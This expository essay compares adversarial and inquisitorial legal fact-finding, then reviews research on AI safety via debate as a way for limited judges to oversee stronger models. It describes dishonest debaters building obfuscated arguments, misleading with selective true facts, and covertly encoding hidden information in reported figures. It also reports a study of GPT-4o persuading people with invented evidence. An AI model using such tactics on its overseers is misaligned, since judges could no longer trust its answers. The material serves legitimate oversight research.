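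Half the students represented one of the men and expected their pay to depend partly on the verdict. The other half were to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and had no stake in the result. Lind and colleagues also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought favored his side.

The partisans searched harder only when most of the facts were against them. When at least half the facts favored their side, they bought about as many as the students who served the court. When only 25 percent did, the partisans bought 26 facts on average and the court's students about 20. This fits the idea that a partisan searches until he has enough to win. It also suggests that people with no stake in the verdict will search a reasonable amount, at least when someone has given them the job and the facts are cheap.

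The partisans sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the students who served the court passed on nearly the same mix of facts as they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would receive from both attorneys together. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the percentage of facts favoring the partisan's side. Where both attorneys had the same role, it is the percentage favoring the side with the weaker case.

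| Roles of the two attorneys | What reached the judge when they found 50–50 | What reached the judge when they found 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both serve the court | about 50–50 | 25–75 |
| One partisan, one serving the court | 60–40 | about 33–67 |
| Both partisan | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |

Two partisans therefore made a lopsided case look closer than it was, mostly because they searched differently. The partisan with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 helped him, while his opponent bought 17, of which about 13 helped her. If each sent only the helpful facts, 35 percent of those reaching the judge would favor the weaker side, close to the 36 percent that Lind and colleagues observed in only eight pairs. Two partisans also gave the judge no more facts in total than the other pairs did, about 18 to 20 in every condition.

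Lind and colleagues point out that this skew could be useful. If the first facts found are unrepresentative, the side they hurt will keep looking and may correct the judge's impression. But if they are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case. In the experiment, the mix of facts a student found stayed the same however long he searched, so the extra effort gave the judge a less accurate view of the evidence as a whole.

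Partisans may also misread what they find. Those who faced another partisan sent the judge slightly more facts that hurt their own clients. Lind and colleagues suggest that they may have mistaken these facts for helpful ones. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students randomly assigned to one side of a case were overestimating that side's chances within 40 minutes. The bias persisted even when they were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy. Such overconfidence may lead an advocate to stop searching too soon. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) also concludes that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence.

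### Who knows what to ask for

Some facts stay hidden because the person they would help doesn't know they exist. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek examined this problem in an experiment published in 2000. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the experiment. In each dispute, a "Mr. Right" deserved to win and a "Mr. Wrong," who had discrediting information, deserved to lose. A "referee" played the judge. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties were in charge of developing and presenting the facts, and the referee said nothing until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the fact-finding, and the parties were only witnesses.

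Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr. Right knew about the discrediting information. When he knew nothing about it ("private information"), the inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the facts and led to more accurate decisions. When he had a clue to its content ("correlated information"), the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

Suppose a buyer sues the seller of a van because its brakes failed. A garage had warned the seller about the brakes before the sale, and the seller will answer a direct question truthfully but volunteer nothing. If the buyer doesn't know that a garage inspected the van, he won't ask about it, and a passive judge will never hear of the warning. A judge who runs the inquiry might routinely ask for all repair records and find it. But if the buyer found the garage's receipt in the glove compartment, he knows exactly which report to demand,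 while a judge who controls the questioning may not think to ask for it.

The adversarial procedure needs an opponent who wants the fact known and has some idea where to look for it. When he has no idea, a routine inquiry is more useful.

In some trials the decisive fact never came out. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used these cases to test whether judges learn from silence, as Shin assumed, and found that they did not. According to Guerra and colleagues, the version published in 2004 reports that the inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these cases, contrary to the prediction drawn from Shin's model. The adversarial judges were also more inclined to divide the disputed money equally. When one party deserves all the money, an equal split avoids the worst possible award but still gives half to the wrong party.

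Guerra and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins with a result more favorable to competition. In it, competition between two experts led them to tell the truth and improved decisions. The experiments therefore do not show that either procedure is more accurate in general.

### What the contest costs

A procedure that relies on the parties also gives them a reason to outspend each other. Guerra and colleagues build on the model in Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* and treat a trial as a contest in which both sides pay their own costs and the higher spender wins. The party in the right gets a head start, which represents the weight of the judge's own inquiry. With damages of 100 at stake and no head start, the two sides spend an average of 100 between them, and the party in the right wins only half the time. With a head start of 50, their average spending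 falls to 50, and the party in the right wins 62.5 percent of the time.

In the laboratory, the more inquisitorial version led to less spending and fewer settlements, and careful defendants won more often. People also took more care to avoid causing harm, although this effect was not always statistically significant. But the gain in correct verdicts is weak evidence for inquisitorial courts, because the design assumes that the judge's inquiry helps the party in the right.

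*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008), by contrast, presents a model in which a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure. But the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation, so the inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls the spending, may still be better.

### Fuller and Langbein

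The best-known defenses of the two procedures concern different mistakes. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller worried that a judge who leads an inquiry needs a theory of the case to know what to ask, and may then favor whatever fits it. He called this the tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". If two advocates develop the case, the judge can wait to form a view until she has heard both.

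The legal historian John Langbein worried about what lawyers do to the evidence. In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), he argued that German courts avoid many of the problems of American litigation by having judges, rather than lawyers, gather the facts. His proposal would take away lawyers' control over the witnesses but keep opposing advocates, since German lawyers still argue for their clients.

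Damaska's analysis supports both concerns. He accepts that a judge who has read the file forms early hypotheses and is more receptive to information that confirms them. But he considers the damage from preparing witnesses very serious. A witness who rehearses with a lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake these additions for real memories. Cross-examination can also make a reliable witness look unreliable.

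John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's argument in 1972, again using a case about a tavern fight. As Damaska describes the experiment, college students served as judges and heard 50 short factual statements, half suggesting that the defendant had acted in lawful self-defense and half that he had not. The researchers had led half the students to expect the defendant to be guilty. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and each read out 25 statements. In the other version, one person read out all 50, with the statements still in two groups.

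The procedure made no significant difference to the verdicts of students without a prior expectation. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when they heard everything from one person. The difference was greatest partway through, when they had heard only the statements suggesting guilt. This supports Fuller's claim that opposing speakers help a judge resist a conclusion she has already half reached.

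Damaska objects that the experiment did not test accuracy. The case had no correct answer, so the biased students who convicted may have been right. It also did not test the presentation of evidence, because the students were apparently meant to accept every statement as true. The exercise resembled closing arguments more than a full trial. It did not test Langbein's argument, because there were no witnesses for a lawyer to coach. It was also not a full test of Fuller's argument, because he was worried about judges who investigate, and the inquisitorial judges in the experiment only listened.

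### From student trials to real courts

Researchers cannot easily settle the question from real verdicts, because they usually have no independent way of knowing what happened. A mock trial lets them hold the facts constant, but they must simplify the procedure to do so. In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Peter Murray describes his attempt at a more realistic comparison, in which students in his 1997 Harvard seminar tried one car accident case under both American and German procedure. The same students played the witnesses and fact finders in both trials, and Murray presided over both. The American lawyers started with a full pretrial file, while the German lawyers had only their own client's materials and public records such as the police report. Murray says a single simulated case cannot show that either system has an advantage.

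The findings about advocates are the most likely to apply to real courts. The law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment left out unfavorable facts and searched harder when they were losing. Practicing lawyers have stronger incentives to do both, although legal duties of disclosure limit what they can withhold. The comparisons of accuracy are less likely to apply, because they depend on who holds the decisive fact and what that person must reveal, and the experimenter sets both. We can also learn little from them about an experienced judge with a detailed file. Experimenters also assign the disputes, whereas many real disputes settle. If high costs lead more people to settle under the adversarial procedure, its courts will hear a different mix of cases.

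### Liking a procedure

*Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that Thibaut and Walker claimed, based on their experiments, that the adversarial procedure was better at establishing the facts and counteracting bias. They also found that participants consistently preferred it, whichever procedure their own country used. This preference does not support the claim about accuracy, because people may prefer a procedure that does not produce more accurate decisions.

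People's sense that the truth came out can depend on who won. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system had provided depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show which system made fewer mistakes.

Thibaut and Walker later distinguished truth from justice. Their theory, as summarized in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, is that the inquisitorial procedure gives priority to truth and the adversarial procedure to a just division between the parties. In three experiments reported there, Sevier (2020) found that the public regards a decision as more legitimate when the procedure's apparent priorities match the goals of the dispute. People may therefore accept an adversarial verdict because they think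 the parties deserved to run their own case, even if an official inquiry would have found out more.

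## Whether the true side has an advantage

Opposing advocates help a judge little if they can make equally convincing cases. The proposal to supervise AI through debate therefore rests on the conjecture that debate favors whichever side is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) state the conjecture as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

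### Why lying might be harder

A lie about a large question often depends on lies about smaller ones, and an opponent can trace these until they reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge has no time to count them, but she can test whether a single number is prime. She asks Alice how many primes are in each half of the range. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

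Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which two people argued over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. They found lying extremely difficult. A liar who says that the cat's green eye is a blade of grass, for example, has to explain why there is no green just above or below it.

Their proposal also requires the judge to vote against any debater she catches lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that, under this rule, a debater who plays optimally never lies if lies are easier to refute than truths. A known weakness of the method is obfuscated arguments, which are so long that neither side can feasibly find the error.

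### When there is no lie to expose

The advocate for supplier B doesn't break that rule by reciting four true facts and leaving out six. The advocate for A has no false statement to trace, so she must supply the missing facts, which can take much longer. Bob wins by exposing one false count, whereas she needs four facts to bring the manager back to even odds and all six to make the manager 80 percent confident in A.

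Irving and colleagues describe a related difficulty with their design, in which a debater wins by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. They note that this becomes subtle when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack any point that is overstated. This would not catch the advocate for B, who can accurately say that each of his facts doubles the odds on B.

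The true side can still have an advantage when neither side can lie. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, which it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake, until the judge had seen six.

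When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest program beat the best of nine possible lies on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The honest program's success rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four when its opponent did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

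It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting. To prove that a digit is not an 8, the honest program would have needed to show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules prevented even though the program had that information.

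### How much room the true side needs

Judges have limited time, so advocates often can't present everything they know. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes debates in which both sides make only true statements and the judge hears a fixed number of them. Like the trusting manager, the judge updates correctly on each fact but does not consider that the debaters chose which facts to show her.

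Suppose the manager lets each advocate present four of the ten facts. She hears four for A and four for B, and stays at 50 percent. If she allows five each, the advocate for B still has only four, so the odds on A are 2 to 1, or 67 percent. With six each, she hears everything and reaches 80 percent. The true side gains only when the limit lets it present more facts than the other side has. With a limit of four, the manager would stay at 50 percent even if the advocate for A had 60 facts. She couldn't learn anything from silence either, because both advocates would have presented as many facts as they were allowed.

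The facts in this example all have the same weight, which is rare in real evidence. The next table adds two cases in which one side has only one fact, but a very strong one. In the first, B has one fact with a likelihood ratio of 16, while A still has six facts, each with a ratio of 2. In the second, A has one fact with a ratio of 64, while B still has four, each with a ratio of 2. The complete evidence gives A a probability of 80 percent in every column.

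| Facts each side may present | A's probability if all facts are equal | A's probability if B has one strong fact | A's probability if A has one strong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A short debate therefore favors the side with the most striking fact. If that side is wrong, an opponent with many modest facts needs time to catch up. If the debate ends before she has presented four of them, the manager would have done better to hear neither side. If the side with the striking fact is right, the manager chooses correctly at once but is too confident.

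Kovařík and Carey show that when facts are independent, the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides leave unsaid. If each side presents its strongest facts first, the judge can also work out how large the error could be. Suppose the manager has heard four equal facts from each side and knows that two remain. Neither of these can have a ratio above 2, so together they can't change her odds by more than a factor of 4. The full evidence could therefore put the probability of A anywhere between 20 and 80 percent.

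Some questions are harder to argue from one side than from the other. Suppose a bridge has 12 cables, each as likely to be sound as not, and the judge must decide whether all of them are sound. If they are, the true side has to show her every one, because after seeing 11 sound cables she still puts the probability at 50 percent, while the other side only has to avoid helping. But if a cable is broken, the true side only has to point to it. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate reaches the right answer if the question depends on no more facts than each side may present, because either side could then present them all by itself. If it depends on even one more, the judge can be completely wrong in the worst case.

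An advocate who wins with the truth can still choose which truths to tell. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can choose those that also serve another purpose. The advocate for A might prefer facts that happen to make a third supplier look bad. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities to a judge who tolerates small errors. The debater can alter neutral figures slightly to convey information about something the judge was never asked to decide. Each round reveals little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing who wins.

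### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If the true side usually has more or better facts, a ban on false statements should hurt the false side more. The experiments by Costello and colleagues provide a test of this. Their 2,724 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was instructed to argue either for it or against it.

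The first experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system with web search scored the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Average accuracy of claims (for / against) |
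|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

When the model could lie, it moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from one. Instructing it to tell the truth made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories but made little difference when it argued against them, even though its claims were now about equally accurate on both sides.

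Part of this gap arose because the model did not always follow its instructions. Under the truth instruction, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was asked to, whereas it almost always complied when asked to argue against one. In many of the failures, it began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. The conversations in which it failed lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. Together with the overall average, this implies that the model raised belief by about 8 points when it did argue for the theory.

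Costello and colleagues also compared the two sides only on topics where the model did not refuse to argue for the theory. Arguing against it still had the larger effect, but by only 3.2 points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.2 to 6.1). This is evidence of a modest advantage for the truth. The difference may mean that there are fewer or weaker true facts in favor of conspiracy theories, but the model may also have made a weaker case for them than it could have.

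Each participant in the experiment heard only one advocate, so the results compare two forms of consultancy and do not show what a debate would have done. The advocates also had room to make many factual claims, averaging about 40 per conversation. A speaker with time for only four might do better with a conspiracy theory, since he would need to find only four suggestive facts.

In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory stronger than the arguments against it (an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they had learned more from them. They also found the model less adversarial when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed less adversarial because people had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so a model arguing against one was challenging their judgment.

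After the model had argued for a theory, participants held a second conversation in which an AI model corrected what they had heard. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending lower than it had been before the first conversation. An opposing advocate might not do as well without the same advantages. Before the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them and checked that they understood this. The correcting model had the full transcript and spoke last. It also had falsehoods to correct, because the first model had been allowed to lie in both of these experiments. When a misleading case contains only true statements, the correction has to supply the missing context, and participants have less reason to feel deceived.

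### Persuasive skill and sincere belief

Better debaters could make the judge more accurate or less, depending on which side their skill helps more. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the correct side wins. If both debaters become more persuasive and her accuracy rises, the correct side must have gained more.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an early experiment with language models, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that optimizing debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The debaters had access to a text that the judges could not see. This supports the conjecture that the true side has an advantage in cases where a debater who is right may be able to point to a passage that proves it. It is weaker evidence about questions with no such passage, or about rhetorical manipulation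 that works equally well for either answer.

The conjecture also assumes that whoever defends the wrong answer knows it is wrong. A debater who sincerely believes a falsehood isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether sincerity matters, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models about each one repeatedly, in different words, to identify each model's consistent position. The models then debated one another, defending both positions, with a weaker model as judge.

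All four models were more persuasive when defending the position they had already taken, which Carro and colleagues regard as support for the conjecture. But another model, comparing the arguments without knowing which were sincere, rated those against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but are unsure whether this applies to AI models.

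A simpler explanation for why the worse arguments won is that the judge may have agreed with the debaters from the start. When both debaters argued at the same time, the judge made 24 judgments on each question, with different models defending each side, and chose the same position about 85 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the debaters and the judge tended to hold the same opinions, sincere arguments would usually have defended positions the judge already accepted.

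When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Kovařík and Carey propose treating a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign that the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. The questions had no answer key, so Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy, and even a clear advantage for sincerity would not have shown that the sincere side was right.

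### When someone can demonstrate the answer

Research on group problem-solving helps explain when the truth should win. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that on mathematical problems, a single member with the right answer can often persuade the rest of the group. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis proposed that this depends on whether the member can demonstrate that the answer is correct, which requires four conditions. The group must agree on a system for judging answers, such as the rules of algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

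An equation can satisfy all four conditions, because anyone who doubts the solution can substitute it and check. The choice between suppliers A and B does not satisfy them all. The advocate for A can prove that a missing fact is true and that her opponent omitted it, but she can't prove how much weight it deserves or that no other facts are still to come. A strict speaking limit also takes away the time she needs.

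When nobody can demonstrate the answer, groups tend to follow the majority, and being right may not help. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that on panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, though the reverse was true on panels of different models.

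## Arguments too costly to refute

An advocate has to find a flaw in her opponent's case before she can show it to the judge. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could say which of Alice's counts was false because he could count the primes himself. The original theory of debate assumed that debaters always have this kind of ability. When people tried debate in practice, they found that a dishonest debater could build a case whose flaw neither side could locate. Much of the later theory is aimed at this problem.

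### What perfect debaters can show a limited judge

To prove their main theoretical result in 2018, Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

If the judge works alone, she can answer only the questions in P. If one advocate can hand her a solution to check, she can settle the questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If an opponent can reply once, she can settle more. If the two sides can alternate for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, she can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can work out with polynomial memory, even if the work takes exponentially long, and most computer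 scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

The board game Go shows how a weak judge can settle hard questions. A novice can't tell who is winning in a complicated position. But if one perfect player claims that Black can win and another denies it, they can play the game out, and the novice only has to count the score. The number of possible games is enormous, but she needs to see only one, because each player chose the best move at every turn. A debate likewise follows only one of many possible lines of argument.

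The outcome of a debate is informative only if the debaters play well. A game between two beginners shows little about who should have won, and perfect play in a debate may take an exponential amount of computation. Irving and colleagues describe their results only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### One false step among many

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they needed the debaters' help.

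Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block most of these. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and then pursue one of them. Others used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the rules let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

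They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A debater with a wrong answer would break it down into many plausible steps, at least one of which had to be false, without knowing which. The opponent didn't know either, so she could honestly tell the judge only that the argument had a flaw somewhere and that any particular step was probably fine.

Such arguments are easy to construct. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is about 50 percent likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He then asserts that the claim is true and that it implies his answer. At least one of these assertions must be false, but his opponent can't tell which. He defends each assertion in the same way, with a new claim that is as likely to be true as false. Barnes and Christiano show that in formal logic exactly one assertion is false after each round, and that any of them is equally likely to be the false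 one. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 assertions are true.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument about physics had around 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

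They illustrate the problem with the question of whether RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does, without finding one. The honest debater reports this result and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor RSA-2048, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

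The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong although he can't say which. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, she will find no error in the honest one and almost certainly none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is more reassuring than failing to find a factor. In the physics debates, they found no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

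They suggest that the trouble comes from how experts know things. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right to be 90 percent confident in an answer, even if she can't write out a justification that a layperson could check step by step. When a dishonest opponent breaks the problem down in an unnatural way, she can't tell from experience which piece is wrong.

This undermines the hope raised by the 2018 result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that debater could verify with it.

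### When every premise is true

An obfuscated argument can be wrong without containing a false statement of fact. One of the two assertions in each round is an inference ("if this claim is true, so is my answer"), and the error may be in that inference.

Barnes and Christiano also encountered a simpler trick, in which all of a debater's claims were correct but together suggested something false. The rules required the honest debater to attack one of the claims, even though each was correct. They therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can now accept every claim and dispute the conclusion they suggest.

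This rule would help the advocate for supplier A. She can agree with all four facts about B and argue that they don't make B the better choice. But she still has to explain why, which is easy if she knows the six missing facts. It is much harder if the evidence is scattered through 5,000 documents that she has no time to read. It may be impossible if her well-founded sense that A is more reliable comes from 20 years of dealing with both companies. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, so it is poorly suited to judgment based on long experience.

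### Writing out every step

One response, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require one debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater looks for a wrong step and points to it, and the judge examines only that step. Since every step is simple and visible, a debater with ordinary computing power can check them all.

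The method covers any problem whose solution a person could verify by carefully reading a written argument, which can be very long but must be polynomial in length. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited power. She always wins if people would answer each question the same way every time, and wins with high probability if their answers vary. Further runs can increase that probability. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafted a contract of several hundred pages, a human rater would need to read only a few sentences of it.

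The paper also gives a theoretical reason for having an opponent. Computer scientists have long known ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a single powerful prover it doesn't trust. These methods require a mathematically precise definition of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind them fail when checking depends on a black box, such as human judgment, which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. They show that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

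The drawback is that the model must write out its whole argument. A model that submits a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning can be quite short even when the version a person could judge is too long for the model to produce. The method therefore gives up what made debate attractive, which was being able to judge a huge argument by examining a small part of it.

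### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) introduces a protocol that restores the shortcut. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to state how likely each one is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess, and he would be right one time in ten. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice has to pick a sub-claim and say whether his estimate for it is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to his error. She will probably pick a true one, which Bob gave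 a 90 percent chance of being true, so his error is 10 percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

But a dishonest Bob can give the same answer when Alice is right. If all ten sub-claims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but each of his ten estimates is off by only 10 points, so Alice has no large error to point to.

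The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a sturdier argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 percent chance of error in each sub-claim can add up to certain error in the conclusion.

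*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. It covers problems that Alice can repeatedly split into sub-claims whose answers she knows, with each step stable. An honest Alice can then expect to come out ahead whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her rewards low without much more computing power than she has, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol can therefore reject a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable, but instability doesn't help a false claim win.

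The guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled about a particular one. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. Bob has a good reply to any strategy she chooses, but the reply depends on her strategy. The proof shows that this reply exists but gives no practical way to find it, because each step of its construction requires the true answers. The proof's bound on the computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

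An earlier version of the proof mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a sub-claim is to be true given the answers to others. The corrected version uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a different protocol.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

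In that protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or choose a sub-claim at random for the debate to pursue.

Suppose a research model produces the claim that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing both. If her conclusion is false, at most half of the papers do, so she is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. These errors are all among the papers she listed. Bob can therefore pick a listed paper at random, without knowing which ones are bad, and his chance of finding an error is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or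 1 in 4.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her. A single error would reverse the conclusion, so Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object that the argument is too fragile. The table shows how his chances depend on the size of the majority Alice claims.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest errors among them if the claim is false | Bob's chance of finding one with a single random check |
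|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | at least 26% |
| 60 | 11 | at least 18% |
| 55 | 6 | at least 11% |
| 50 | 1 | at least 2% |

For other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If he then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting an error is at least 1 in ρ whenever the conclusion is false. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, 17 errors would reverse the conclusion, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is just under 4. This is the same property as the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

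A judge may be unable to tell whether even one paper is correct, so Alice may have to split that claim too. Suppose she divides each claim into 99 parts, and the debate goes through three levels before it reaches a question the judge can answer. Alice and Bob agree beforehand that ρ may not exceed 4 at any level. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance at each level of following a false sub-claim to the next, so he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each run. About 190 independent runs would give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once, whereas a full search would cover 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, branches.

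This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every individual question, so Alice can't get away with an error by confining it to a few unusual cases. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable and practical than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

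Alice can't win with this argument if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, even though the claim is then true. She also can't win with a long mathematical proof in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could use a proof-checking program for mathematical sub-claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They expect much of empirical science and legal argument to be stable enough for debate.

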